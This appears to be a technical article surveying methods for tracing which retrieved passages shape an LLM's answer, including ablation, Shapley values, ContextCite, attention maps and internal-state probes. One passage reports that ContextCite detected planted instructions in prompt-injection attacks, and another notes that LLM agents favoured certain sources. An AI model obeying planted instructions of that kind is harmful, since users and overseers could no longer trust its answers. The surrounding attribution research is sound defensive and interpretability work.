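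| Situation | Leave-one-out drop for each | Shapley value for each |
|---|---|---|
| Either passage is enough | 0 | 0.5 |
| Each passage adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The model needs both | 1 | 0.5 |

A developer who calculates both scores can tell the three apart, but the number of runs can make this impractical. Leave-one-out requires one extra run per passage, while exact Shapley values require a run for every subset, which means 16 runs for four passages, 1,024 for ten, and about $3\times10^{29}$ for 98. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) defines a Shapley value for each retrieved document and each token of the answer, which is practical only with a handful of documents.

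### How ContextCite estimates influence

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, gets by with far fewer runs because it guesses that only a few parts of the context matter. It works as follows:

1. Split the context into parts, usually sentences.
2. Make a shortened context by keeping or dropping each sentence at random, with equal chances. Repeat this a few dozen times.
3. For each shortened context, calculate the probability $p$ of the original answer and convert it to a logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
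4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the logit from which sentences were present.
5. Read the weight of each sentence in the formula as its score.

The logit is there because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, while a sum of weights can. Logits have no such limits. The fit itself is a LASSO regression, which chooses the weights $w$ and a constant $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_{i}\bigl(y_i-b-w\cdot v_i\bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$$

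Here $y_i$ is the logit in run $i$, and $v_i$ is a list with a one for each sentence present in that run and a zero for each sentence absent. The second term penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero.

In the paper's main example, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and 32 ablations (runs with some sentences removed) were enough for an accurate fit. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. Attribution still takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer, but the runs can happen in parallel, and the same runs can be used for every statement in the answer.

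The passages in the museum example violate the assumption that effects add up. An ordinary fit to the four logits, without the penalty, gives weights of about 3.03 for A and 2.86 for B, with a constant of −1.61.

| Passages besides C and D | Actual logit | Predicted logit | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.94 | 4.28 | 0.99 |
| A | 2.75 | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| B | 2.59 | 1.25 | 0.78 |
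| neither | −2.94 | −1.61 | 0.17 |

The formula overestimates what A and B do together and underestimates what each does alone. No choice of two weights can fix this, because adding the second passage barely changes the actual logit, while the formula must add the same amount every time. The scores are still more useful than the leave-one-out drops, since they at least show that A and B both matter. (With two passages, they equal the Shapley values calculated on logits. With more passages the two methods weight the combinations differently.)

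ContextCite can detect the pair because about 8 of its 32 random contexts lack both A and B. If five passages gave the same price, only about one context in 32 would lack all five, leaving very little data on how the answer changes without them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear formula to fail when many sources repeat the same information.

### Checking the scores

Two measures test whether attribution scores predict what the model does. The top-$k$ log-probability drop removes the $k$ highest-scoring passages and measures how far the log-probability of the original answer falls:

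$$\log f(\text{all passages})-\log f(\text{all except the top } k)$$

A larger drop is better because it means the method found passages that affect the answer. In the museum case, removing only A gives a drop of 0.02, while removing both A and B gives a drop of 2.94, so the same method can look useless or excellent depending on $k$.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses random ablations instead. It adds up the scores of the passages left in each ablation, then compares the ranking of these sums with the ranking of the actual probabilities. An LDS of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

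Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that users calculate the LDS on a few held-out ablations to decide whether to trust the scores. This is sensible but can miss redundancy. In the museum example, the summed weights put the four contexts in the right order (both, A, B, neither), so the LDS is a perfect 1, even though every predicted logit is off by about 1.33. The leave-one-out drops also have an LDS of 1. Comparing predicted and actual logits would reveal the problem.

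In the 2024 experiments, ContextCite with 32 ablations matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. The tests covered questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that need several documents, and news summaries. ContextCite also did well at finding planted instructions, giving the planted text the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. The paper's main text reports a rate above 95% for both kinds of attack tested, but its breakdown lists 90% and 85% for two small tests on Phi-3-mini.

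Newer results are more mixed. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tests ContextCite against three later methods on LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. ContextCite still had the highest LDS in all nine combinations of model and main dataset, from 0.77 to 0.97. On the top-1 drop, AttriBoT, a fast approximation of leave-one-out, scored much higher than ContextCite on Qwen3-8B (99.75 against 61.66 on Wikipedia questions) but much lower on LLaMA3-8B (38.94 against 64.23). No method can score higher than exact leave-one-out on this measure, because exact leave-one-out always picks the passage whose removal causes the largest drop. AttriBoT's poor result on LLaMA3-8B must therefore come from its shortcuts or from differences in the set-up.

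Trinh and colleagues add that each measure gives higher scores to methods built on the same idea. The LDS is high when there is a good linear fit to random ablations, which is what ContextCite produces.

### Progress since 2024

Much of the later work makes the same measurements with less computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) reuses stored results for the unchanged part of a prompt, tests large blocks of text before smaller ones, and can use a small model in place of a large one. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses ablations only for training, then estimates influence from attention weights with a fraction of the computation.

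*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, November 2026) gives a method for estimating all the leave-one-out values to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$. The method needs on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ runs, however long the context is. It fades passages out gradually instead of deleting them, and uses the model's gradients, which show how the output responds to a small change in every passage at once. The paper's proof assumes that the model's response to fading is smooth enough. The paper also proves that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do fundamentally better.

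The experiment is tiny, as Liaw and colleagues acknowledge. It used a one-billion-parameter model and 12 passages, only one of which contained the answer. They calculated that passage's effect exactly and estimated the other 11. With 12 passages, ordinary leave-one-out may well be faster. A faster method also has the same weakness as leave-one-out, so it would still give 0.02 and 0.01 for the museum question.

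Another improvement handles statements that depend on earlier statements. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34 years old. Because the test holds the first sentence fixed, the model can still calculate his age after the source is removed, so the second sentence seems to have no source. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies attribution repeatedly, first from the age to the birth year and then from the birth year to the context. In tests on conversations with agents, where such chains are common, this raised the share of true sources found from 41.6% to 85.7%, with ContextCite as the scoring method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

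### How often sources repeat each other

Leave-one-out would be good enough if redundancy were rare. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how common redundancy is in long documents with charts and tables. One question is what share of voters saw "more mudslinging than in past elections". The official source is a chart on page 7, but the same percentage also appears in the text beside it and in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

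In one benchmark, 19.5% of questions had at least one such copy outside the official source. A second benchmark supplies 15 candidate passages and images per question, which is closer to LLM search. In 52% of its questions, at least one required fact had two or more supporting candidates. Claude, an LLM, annotated the questions, and two people independently checked 60 of them. They confirmed most of the copies Claude had marked but also found some it had missed, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher.

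The team then covered the official source with a grey box and asked the question again. When a copy of the fact remained elsewhere in the input, 76–94% of previously correct answers stayed correct. When boxes covered every copy, only 20–53% did. Of the correct answers, 41–56% stayed correct when only the official source was covered but failed when every copy was, so testing that source alone would have suggested that they didn't depend on it. The ranges span four models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, each tested on only 25 to 32 questions.

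Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on these documents, with 128 ablations and a text model. When copies were present, the official source scored about a third as high as it did in documents without copies. The copies together scored about as high as a single source would have. Adding up the scores of passages that state the same fact would therefore recover most of the credit.

Masking the copies requires finding them first. The team's automatic detector found only about 55% of the pages with copies, even after a reviewer credited it with genuine copies that the annotations had missed. For the three models with a full comparison, masking the copies it found still closed 78% of the gap between masking one source and masking them all.

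Yuan and colleagues separate three easily confused questions. Removing A tests whether the answer needs A, and removing both A and B tests whether it needs the fact they share. The third question is which of the two the model actually used. Neither test can answer it, though a reader who sees "48 euros [B]" might want to know.

### RAGE: searching for the smallest change that alters the answer

*RAGE Against the Machine* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024) presents RAGE, an interactive tool that searches for the smallest set of sources whose removal changes the model's answer. The tool does not give influence scores.

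RAGE tries single sources first, then pairs, then groups of three, and stops when the answer changes or it reaches a limit. Among groups of the same size, it tries the most relevant first. The user chooses whether relevance comes from the search engine's scores or the model's attention. To compare two answers, RAGE converts them to lowercase and strips punctuation and extra spaces. This works for short answers such as "Roger Federer", but two long answers with the same meaning and different wording would count as different.

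For the museum question, RAGE would remove A, B, C and D one at a time and get 48 every time. It would then try pairs, and removing both A and B would change the answer. RAGE can also start from an empty context and search for the smallest set of sources that produces the answer, which would probably be A or B alone. Together, these results describe the redundancy more clearly than a pair of scores, because they show that either source is enough to produce 48 and that the developer has to remove both to get rid of it.

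RAGE also tests whether the order of the sources affects the answer. It tries possible orderings, starting with those most similar to the original, until one changes the answer. Ten sources have more than 3.6 million orderings, so the user can ask for a random sample to get a broader overview. RAGE can also place the most relevant sources at the beginning and end of the context, where some models use information more reliably than in the middle.

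RAGE shows how often each answer came up across the tested contexts in a pie chart, and lists the combinations or orderings behind each answer in a table. Where possible, it adds a rule, such as "every combination that led to this answer included document 1". Such a rule is a good clue, but it describes only the combinations tested. In a small sample, a document could appear in every combination that led to an answer by chance.

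The paper demonstrates the tool with three tennis questions, using Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion parameters:

- **Who is the best of Djokovic, Federer and Nadal?** The model chose Federer. Every combination that gave this answer included the first document, which ranks players by match wins. Moving that document to second place changed the answer to Djokovic.
- **Who won the most recent US Open women's title?** The model correctly answered Coco Gauff, the 2023 champion, from the last document. When RAGE moved that document towards the middle, the model named the 2022 champion, Iga Swiatek.
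- **How often was Djokovic Player of the Year from 2010 to 2019?** The model answered five. RAGE identified five documents, one for each winning year, and the answer stayed the same in every ordering sampled.

The first two cases show an effect of changing only the order of the sources, which removing sources alone would miss. But they are chosen demonstrations on an old, small model, so they provide little evidence of how often order matters in current services. The paper doesn't test whether people understand answers better with RAGE than without it.

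### When the model already knows the answer

A passage can also duplicate what the model learned in training. Suppose the model had already learned the museum's old price, so that the probability of "48" with neither A nor B is 0.90 instead of 0.05, and the other three figures stay the same. The leave-one-out drops are still 0.02 and 0.01, because they never use the case with neither passage. The Shapley values fall from 0.455 and 0.445 to 0.03 and 0.02. Leave-one-out can therefore give the same result whether another passage duplicates the one removed or the model didn't need either passage. Shapley values differ between these two cases, but they don't show whether the model read the price page or ignored it.

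Trinh and colleagues studied this problem by controlling what the models had learned. They started with 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity and gave each one a context of six segments. Three segments came from documents that they then used to train the models further, and three came from documents they left out. GPT-4o joined the segments into one smooth text. When the models answered without any context, the extra training raised accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for LLaMA3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B, so the models had learned something relevant.

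The team compared four attribution methods before and after the training. Two were ContextCite and AttriBoT. The third, TracLLM, repeatedly halves the context and follows the highest-scoring parts. The fourth, from *TokenShapley* (2025), scores individual tokens using similarities between the model's internal states, while the other three rely on the probability of the answer.

They first took the segment that each method ranked highest and measured two things on the original model: how much of the benefit of the full context this segment restored by itself, and how much was lost when only this segment was missing. They then checked how well the method's rankings agreed before and after training, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top ranks. The results for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, were:

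| Method | Benefit restored by the top segment alone | Benefit lost without it | Agreement of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 57% | 7% | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 62% | 5% | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 56% | 7% | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 86% | 25% | 0.37 |

Redundancy again explains the difference between the first two columns. A single segment often provided most of the support for an answer, but the others could replace it. Across all three models, agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. A combined score for the usefulness of the top segments and the stability of the rankings ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 out of 1. After training, the scores of the three probability-based methods fell, while TokenShapley's changed only slightly.

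Low agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how closely two runs of the same method on the same model would agree, particularly for ContextCite, which uses random ablations. The downward shift is better evidence, because we would expect it when a model no longer depends on the text.

Trinh and colleagues also adapted each method to label segments as learned in training or available only in the context. None did much better than chance (50%), and the best result was 52%, from TokenShapley on LLaMA3-8B. None of the methods was designed for this, so the researchers had to invent the labelling rules, but results were still close to chance when they tried every possible threshold on the two smaller models. Even a perfect measure of influence might not have matched the labels, because they record which documents the model trained on, not whether it relied on that training for a particular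 answer.

Whether any of this counts as a failure depends on what the score should measure. Trinh and colleagues distinguish the influence of a passage's text from the influence of the knowledge in it. Removing the passage takes away the text but leaves whatever the model has already learned about the subject. They argue that a faithful method should give a helpful passage a high score even if the model has already learned the same information, because a system that discards low-scoring passages may remove evidence that readers need.

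The danger is real, but the requirement changes the question from influence to support. If the model would have written 48 without the price page, a near-zero influence score for that page is correct. Someone choosing which evidence to keep or show to readers wants to know whether the page supports the statement, and a support check tests that directly.

### Changing a fact instead of removing it

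A low score also doesn't mean the model ignored the passage. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tests this by editing facts. In the museum example, this would mean changing the price from 48 to, say, 57 in every passage that mentions it and asking again. If the model now writes 57, it took the price from the context, and if it still writes 48, it used its memory. Editing every copy keeps redundancy between passages from hiding the effect.

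Across six open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of testable claims came from the model's memory. The share depended on how far the researchers shifted the dates. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when they shifted years by 2 to 5, and 16.3% when they shifted them by 120 to 200. A model may read a passage and reject an absurd date, which the test would count as memory, so the results from smaller shifts are more informative about ordinary use.

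The same model could produce the original value for 220 of the claims without any context. In 191 of these cases (87%), it still followed the edited passages. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar figure using a classifier, which attributed 87.1% of answers to the context when either the context or the model's memory would have sufficed. The close match may be partly luck, but both results suggest that models usually follow the passages even when they could answer from memory.

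Deleting passages did poorly at distinguishing claims based on the model's memory from those based on the context. Abbas and colleagues scored how well each method separated the two, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across the six models, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B. They argue that deleting a passage removes support without making the model choose between two values, whereas editing it forces that choice. Their own best signal, which compares the model's certainty about the disputed figure with and without the context, averaged 0.79, which they still consider too inaccurate for flagging individual citations.

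### What outsiders can test

The methods differ in how much access they require:

| Method | Runs of the model | What the tester must read from it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One per passage, plus the original | Probability of the original answer |
| Exact Shapley values | One per subset of passages | Probability of the original answer |
| ContextCite | 32 or more | Probability of the original answer |
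| Liaw and colleagues' method | Depends on the accepted error | Gradients |
| RAGE | Until the answer changes, up to a limit | The text of the answer |
| Editing a fact | One per fact, plus the original | The text of the answer |

Abbas and colleagues note that closed frontier models don't expose the token probabilities their detector needs. An outsider can sometimes estimate a probability instead by asking the same question many times and counting how often "48" appears. This works for large effects, such as 0.95 versus 0.05, which a few answers would be enough to distinguish, but distinguishing 0.95 from 0.93 with reasonable confidence would take about 1,100 answers per context.

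Another option is to train a substitute model. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains a 181-million-parameter model to imitate how larger models, including OpenAI's closed GPT-4o-Mini, connect prompts and responses. The attribution scores describe the substitute, so their usefulness depends on how well it matches the original.

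*MaxShapley* (2025) is a method for LLM search that avoids rerunning the answering model. A language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. The method then uses Shapley values to divide the credit for each point among the sources. For "48 euros", A and B would share the credit equally. This may be a fair way to pay publishers, but it measures how well a source supports the answer, not whether the answer would change without it.

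All the tests that rerun the model also require control over the context, which is the bigger obstacle for anyone studying a finished product. A researcher can send passages A to D to a company's model through its programming interface, then remove B and compare the answers. But the company's search product may use different instructions, different extracts from the pages and perhaps a different model, and its users can't delete a passage from the prompt. The museum could change the price on its own page and ask again, but the new text might also change which pages the search retrieves. Google and OpenAI don't have this problem with their own services because they control both the prompt and the model.

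## Attention: what internal signals show about the sources used

Companies that run their own models can also record what happens inside the model while it writes. They usually start with attention, the mechanism through which a language model takes in information from the text so far. When the model is about to write "48", it gives every token in the prompt a weight, and a tool can colour the passages by weight. Making this map takes much less computation than running dozens of ablations, but it is less clear whether the map shows which passage produced the number.

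### From token weights to a passage score

At position $i$, the model computes a score $s_{ij}$ for each token $j$ so far and turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It then uses the weights to combine the tokens' value vectors $v_j$, which are lists of numbers that carry each token's information:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}},\qquad h_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}v_j$$

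For example, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The result, $h_i$, feeds into the later steps that choose the next token.

A unit that does this is called an attention head. Each layer of the model has several heads, and each head computes its own weights. Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, has 1,024 heads in total.

The simplest score for a passage is the sum of its tokens' weights. Suppose one head gives newspaper article B a weight of 0.25 on "48", 0.05 on "annual", 0.04 on "euros", 0.03 on "pass" and a total of 0.03 on its other tokens. B's score in this head is then 0.40. The table adds a second head and the other passages, again with invented numbers. The rest of each head's weight falls on the instructions, the question and the answer so far.

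| Passage | Tokens | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average of both heads | Average per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (price page, 48 euros) | 200 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| B (newspaper, 48 euros) | 100 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C (old blog post, 40 euros) | 20 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| D (opening hours) | 80 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Passage B ranks first in head 1, but passage A ranks first in the average. After adjusting for length, passage C ranks first, although it doesn't contain the figure 48. Sums favour long passages and per-token averages favour short ones, so neither is obviously the right choice.

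The choice matters in real models too. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared three common ways of combining heads: the average, the maximum, and "rollout", which follows the weights through successive layers. It measured agreement with $r^2$, the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line fit to another set explains. This share ranged from about 0.67 to 0.96 between the average and the maximum, but was never above 0.054 between rollout and either of the others. Two tools that both display attention could therefore highlight quite different text.

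### RAGViz: attention on the retrieved documents

*RAGViz* (Wang, He and Xiong, 2024) is an open-source tool for people who build or study RAG systems. It combines a search index, a language model and an interface that shows how much attention the model gives to each retrieved document for each part of an answer.

The index spreads the documents' embeddings over several machines. Each machine looks for the closest matches to the query in its own share, and a main server reranks these and keeps the number the user requested. In the demonstration, the tool searched web pages from The Pile, an open collection of text for training language models. The team also tested it with 80 million English pages from ClueWeb22, another collection.

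The model receives only a snippet of each document. RAGViz can take the first 128 tokens, or slide a 128-token window along the document and keep the stretch whose embedding best matches the query. The sliding window took a median of 8.4 seconds and raised the average similarity only from 0.9746 to 0.9750, so Wang and colleagues found the delay hard to justify. However, similarity is a weak test of whether a snippet contains the answer. The first 128 tokens of a museum's page could be a menu and a welcome message, which would resemble the question without containing the price.

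Llama-2-7B then writes an answer of up to 100 tokens. The fast software that generates the answer doesn't return attention weights, so RAGViz runs the finished text through the model again to collect them. When the user drags the mouse across words in the answer, RAGViz highlights the document tokens with the most attention and shows a total for each document, averaged over all heads and layers. The user can also switch off documents or individual tokens and compare the new and old answers side by side.

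With the first-128-tokens method, the median time per query was 5.39 seconds, and 95% of queries took no more than 7.13 seconds. Generating the answer took about 1.5 seconds of this, and the extra pass for attention took about 1.2.

In one example, the model answered a question about the tallest mountain in the world by naming Everest. It added that Mount McKinley in Alaska may be the tallest when measured from base to summit, at 32,000 feet, which is far too high. With the first document switched off, the model mentioned only Everest. In another example, an answer to "What is HTML?" spent several sentences on tags. The highlights pointed to a document about tags, and removing it produced a more general answer. Wang and colleagues call this a hallucination caused by a document, although the sentences about tags were broadly correct.

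They propose a rule for diagnosing errors. If the model concentrated its attention on particular documents, the error probably came from them, and if it didn't, the error may have come from learned knowledge. When asked "Why do pigs fly?", the model wrote a phrase about "physical structure" without strong attention to any document, so they attribute the phrase to learned knowledge.

The paper doesn't test this rule. Its measurements, on 50 short general-knowledge queries, cover only speed and the similarity of snippets. It doesn't compare the highlighted documents with those whose removal changes the answer, or study whether users find errors faster. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the tool assumes higher attention means greater influence, and that this needs more research. The document switch is the more convincing feature, because it tests a document's influence directly. Like leave-one-out,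 it can miss sources that repeat each other, unless the user switches them off together.

### Why high attention doesn't prove influence

The argument behind an attention map goes roughly like this:

1. While writing the statement, the model gave passage P more attention than any other passage.
2. So P contributed the most information to the answer.
3. This information made the statement more likely.
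4. So the model would have been less likely to write the statement without P.

The opening claim depends on how the tool combines heads and adjusts for length. Even with an agreed method, the weight alone doesn't determine how much a token contributes. *Warranted Attention* (2026) defines the contribution as the weight multiplied by the value vector, $\alpha_{ij}v_j$. If the values were single numbers, a token with weight 0.6 and value 0.1 would contribute 0.06, while a token with weight 0.2 and value 2 would contribute 0.4.

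Information from a document can also reach the answer indirectly, through the words of the question. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" as a document and asked for the capital of Uganda. The model's internal state at "Uganda" in the question seemed to record that the word also appeared in the document, and this affected whether the model added a citation. An attention map drawn from the end of the answer could therefore make information from the document appear to come from the question.

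The third step fails if the information counts against the statement. For example, the model may attend strongly to the blog post's 40 euros, which may make it slightly less likely to write 48. The conclusion fails when sources repeat each other, as A and B do.

Researchers had a version of this dispute before today's LLMs existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied small recurrent networks with one attention layer, on tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive. They ranked the words by attention and by leave-one-out, then compared the two rankings. Average agreement ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across datasets, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings.

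Jain and Wallace also looked for different attention weights that would give the same prediction. In one negative review, the network had put a lot of weight on "waste". They found weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the prediction unchanged. They argued that highlighting "waste" as the reason was therefore misleading.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that a network learns its attention together with its other parts, so replacing the attention weights for one review at a time doesn't produce a realistic alternative. They also argued that attention could explain a prediction even if other explanations were possible. When they trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention, they found alternatives, but less extreme ones.

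They then gave the weights to a simpler model that reads each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights evidently contained useful information about which words mattered. But on a medical task, the original and alternative weights did equally well.

Wiegreffe and Pinter have the stronger argument about alternative weights, because a network that could have reached the same prediction another way still reached it in one particular way. But they called the comparison with leave-one-out convincing, and that comparison matters more for judging influence.

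Chlenski and colleagues offer newer evidence from transformers, the type of network behind LLMs. On yes-or-no questions about short texts, average attention was very similar across open models, with a median $r^2$ of 0.90. But attention in one model accounted for less than 1% of the variation in another model's leave-one-out effects.

This overstates the case against attention. The effects differed between models, with a median $r^2$ of only 0.40 among the open ones. They could also be towards "yes" or towards "no", whereas attention weights can't be negative. The figure could therefore be close to zero even if attention tracked the size of each effect quite well.

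### Learning how much each head should count

A better test compares attention and ablation within the same model. In earlier experiments by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, attention averaged across heads identified influential sources well in some models and badly in others. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* offers a likely explanation, which is that averaging mixes useful heads with the rest. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a kicker's field goals, one head put high weight on the three distances in the match report, while two others put high weight on apparently unrelated text.

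The method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient:

$$\text{score}(P)=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(P)$$

Here $a_{\ell h}(P)$ is the total weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to passage $P$, averaged over the tokens of the statement, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the coefficient learned for that head. If AT2 learned coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two heads in the museum example, B would score 0.37 and A 0.23, the reverse of their order in the plain average.

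AT2 learns the coefficients from ablations. The researchers ran the model on 32 randomly shortened versions of the context in each of 2,000 training examples. All coefficients started equal, as in plain averaging. Training then adjusted them so that the summed scores of the remaining sources matched changes in the probability of the original text as closely as possible.

The tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini for summarization and question answering, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B for tracing answers back to its intermediate text. AT2 consistently beat average attention and a gradient method, both on the drop after removing the five highest-scoring sources and on the LDS. It was about as accurate as fitting a separate ContextCite-style formula to each example with at least 32 ablations, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from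 a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

Training AT2 takes about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model. Once trained, it can score a new answer in less than half the time of one run, even if the system has to recompute the attention weights. Compared with running 32 ablations per answer, AT2 would save compute overall after roughly 2,000 answers. The training is a lot of compute for somebody debugging a few questions, but trivial for a search service.

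Shortening the context with AT2 also improved the answers. In a test with 4,000 questions that each required two passages among many distractors, keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores helped more than selecting passages by average attention or by 32 ablations.

The paper makes a good case that attention contains information about influence, if someone first calibrates it against ablations. Developers have to repeat the training for each model because the useful heads are in different places. In Phi-3.5-mini they were mostly in the middle layers, while in the other two models they were more spread out.

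AT2 can't be more informative than the effects it learns to predict. Like ContextCite, it adds up separate scores, so it has the same trouble with repeated sources. The problem that Trinh and colleagues found with facts the model already knows probably affects AT2 too, though they didn't test it.

### Signals beyond attention weights

Attention heads bring in information from the context, but much of a model's learned knowledge is in its feed-forward layers, which process each token's internal state between the attention steps. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) measured both to detect answers that contradict the retrieved passages or add something unsupported.

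For each attention head, the method takes the 10% of context tokens with the most attention and measures how similar the model's internal states for those tokens are to its state for the new token. High similarity suggests that the model kept the information it had attended to. For each feed-forward layer, the method converts the internal states before and after the layer into next-word probabilities and measures how much they differ. A large difference suggests that the layer added a lot of learned knowledge. The final score rises with this difference and falls with the similarity.

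ReDeEP tested its score on RAGTruth, where people had marked unsupported content in answers by Llama-2-7B. The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen answer with unsupported content scores higher than a randomly chosen answer without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. ReDeEP reached 0.75 and the best competing method reached 0.73, so the practical gain was small.

Sun and colleagues concluded that most of these errors arose because the model lost information after attending to it, and fewer because it had overlooked the passage. This weakens RAGViz's diagnostic rule, because a model can concentrate its attention on a correct passage and still write something wrong. A user who followed the rule would then blame the document.

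*FACTUM* (2026), which looks for false citations in long reports, found that strong feed-forward activity accompanied correct citations, so such activity isn't always a warning sign.

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a different signal, the features found by a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a model's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something people can recognise. The paper's detector, RAGLens, records each feature's highest activation anywhere in the answer, selects the features most informative about the human labels, and adds up their effects.

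In Llama-3.1-8B, one feature became active on unsupported numbers and times, such as "at the age of 34" when the context gave no age. Another became active on words that appeared in the context. RAGLens had an AUC of 0.84 on the same Llama-2-7B test as ReDeEP.

RAGLens worked less well on tasks it wasn't trained on. A Llama-2-7B detector trained on summaries scored 0.83 on question answering, but one trained on texts written from data tables scored only 0.54 on summaries. The researchers then gave Llama-2-7B the words RAGLens had flagged and asked it to revise 450 answers. People checked 45 of these, and the share they judged to contain unsupported content fell from 71% to 56%.

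ReDeEP and RAGLens both use the model's internal state, but they learn from human labels that mark whether a statement is supported by the retrieved sources, not where it came from. RAGLens can also use one model to check text written by another. This helps find errors, but the checking model's internal state can't show where the other model got its information.

The classifiers in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* address more directly where an answer came from, because their training labels distinguish context from memory. When a model knew the answer and the passage was irrelevant, they correctly attributed 92% of answers to memory. But all of them did worse when the exact answer appeared in an unrelated passage, so they seem to rely partly on matching words.

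Van Dort and Heuss changed the internal state instead of only reading it. They ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on each question, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated sentence of the same structure. They then copied parts of the internal state from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured how much the model's preference for starting a citation changed:

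$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{patched}-\text{unrelated}}{\text{relevant}-\text{unrelated}}$$

Each term is the model's preference for an opening bracket over a full stop. A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the citation, and 0 means it had no effect.

Many parts of the model contributed to the decision to cite. Disrupting a single attention head could remove more than 60% of the effect, but no head could produce a citation on its own. Strengthening the relevant parts by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations. On harder questions with several documents, the same change raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

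Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on a shallow cue: whether the question and the document mention the same name. They also find that the model's internal state at the answer wasn't among the strongest influences on the citation. This fits the planting experiments, in which a few matching words could attract a citation.

The experiment may exaggerate the role of names, however, because the unrelated sentences were about other subjects, so a matching name was a good sign of relevance. A document about Uganda that didn't mention its capital would have been a harder test. Van Dort and Heuss also didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap.

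### Who can read these signals

All these methods need access to the model's weights or to the internal states it computes. RAGViz needs attention weights, and AT2 also needs the probabilities of the original answer during training. ReDeEP needs the states before and after each feed-forward layer it uses. RAGLens needs a sparse autoencoder trained for the particular model, and activation patching must overwrite states during a run.

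A company can do all of this with its own model, but outsiders need open models. Chlenski and colleagues point out that the APIs of most widely used models provide, at most, the probabilities of a few likely tokens. The APIs for the Claude and GPT-5 families didn't provide even those when the team ran its comparison in 2026.

Outsiders who can't inspect a closed model could study an open one instead. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage most influenced OpenAI's closed GPT-4o. They did this by removing sentences and rerunning Qwen, not by using its attention weights. For the third of prompts where one piece of text most strongly supported the answer, the predictions were correct 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing the sentence with the most words in common and 29% for chance. For the other prompts, Qwen's accuracy fell to 47%.

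## Selection: seeing and changing what the model is given to read

Attention maps and ablations start from the passages in the prompt, so they can show how the model used passages A to D, but not why notice E, which has the correct price of 52 euros, never reached the prompt. That depends on selection: which queries the system tried, which passages it found, which it dropped, and who made these decisions.

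In most LLM search, the company and its software decide what the model is given to read. Models may also prefer certain sources. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), LLM agents favoured items from certain sources even when other items met the same requirements. A few experimental tools let a person review the passages before the model writes its answer.

### What citations can't show

The answer "48 euros [B]" would look the same whether the search never found E, dropped it at rank seven or passed it to a model that did not use it.

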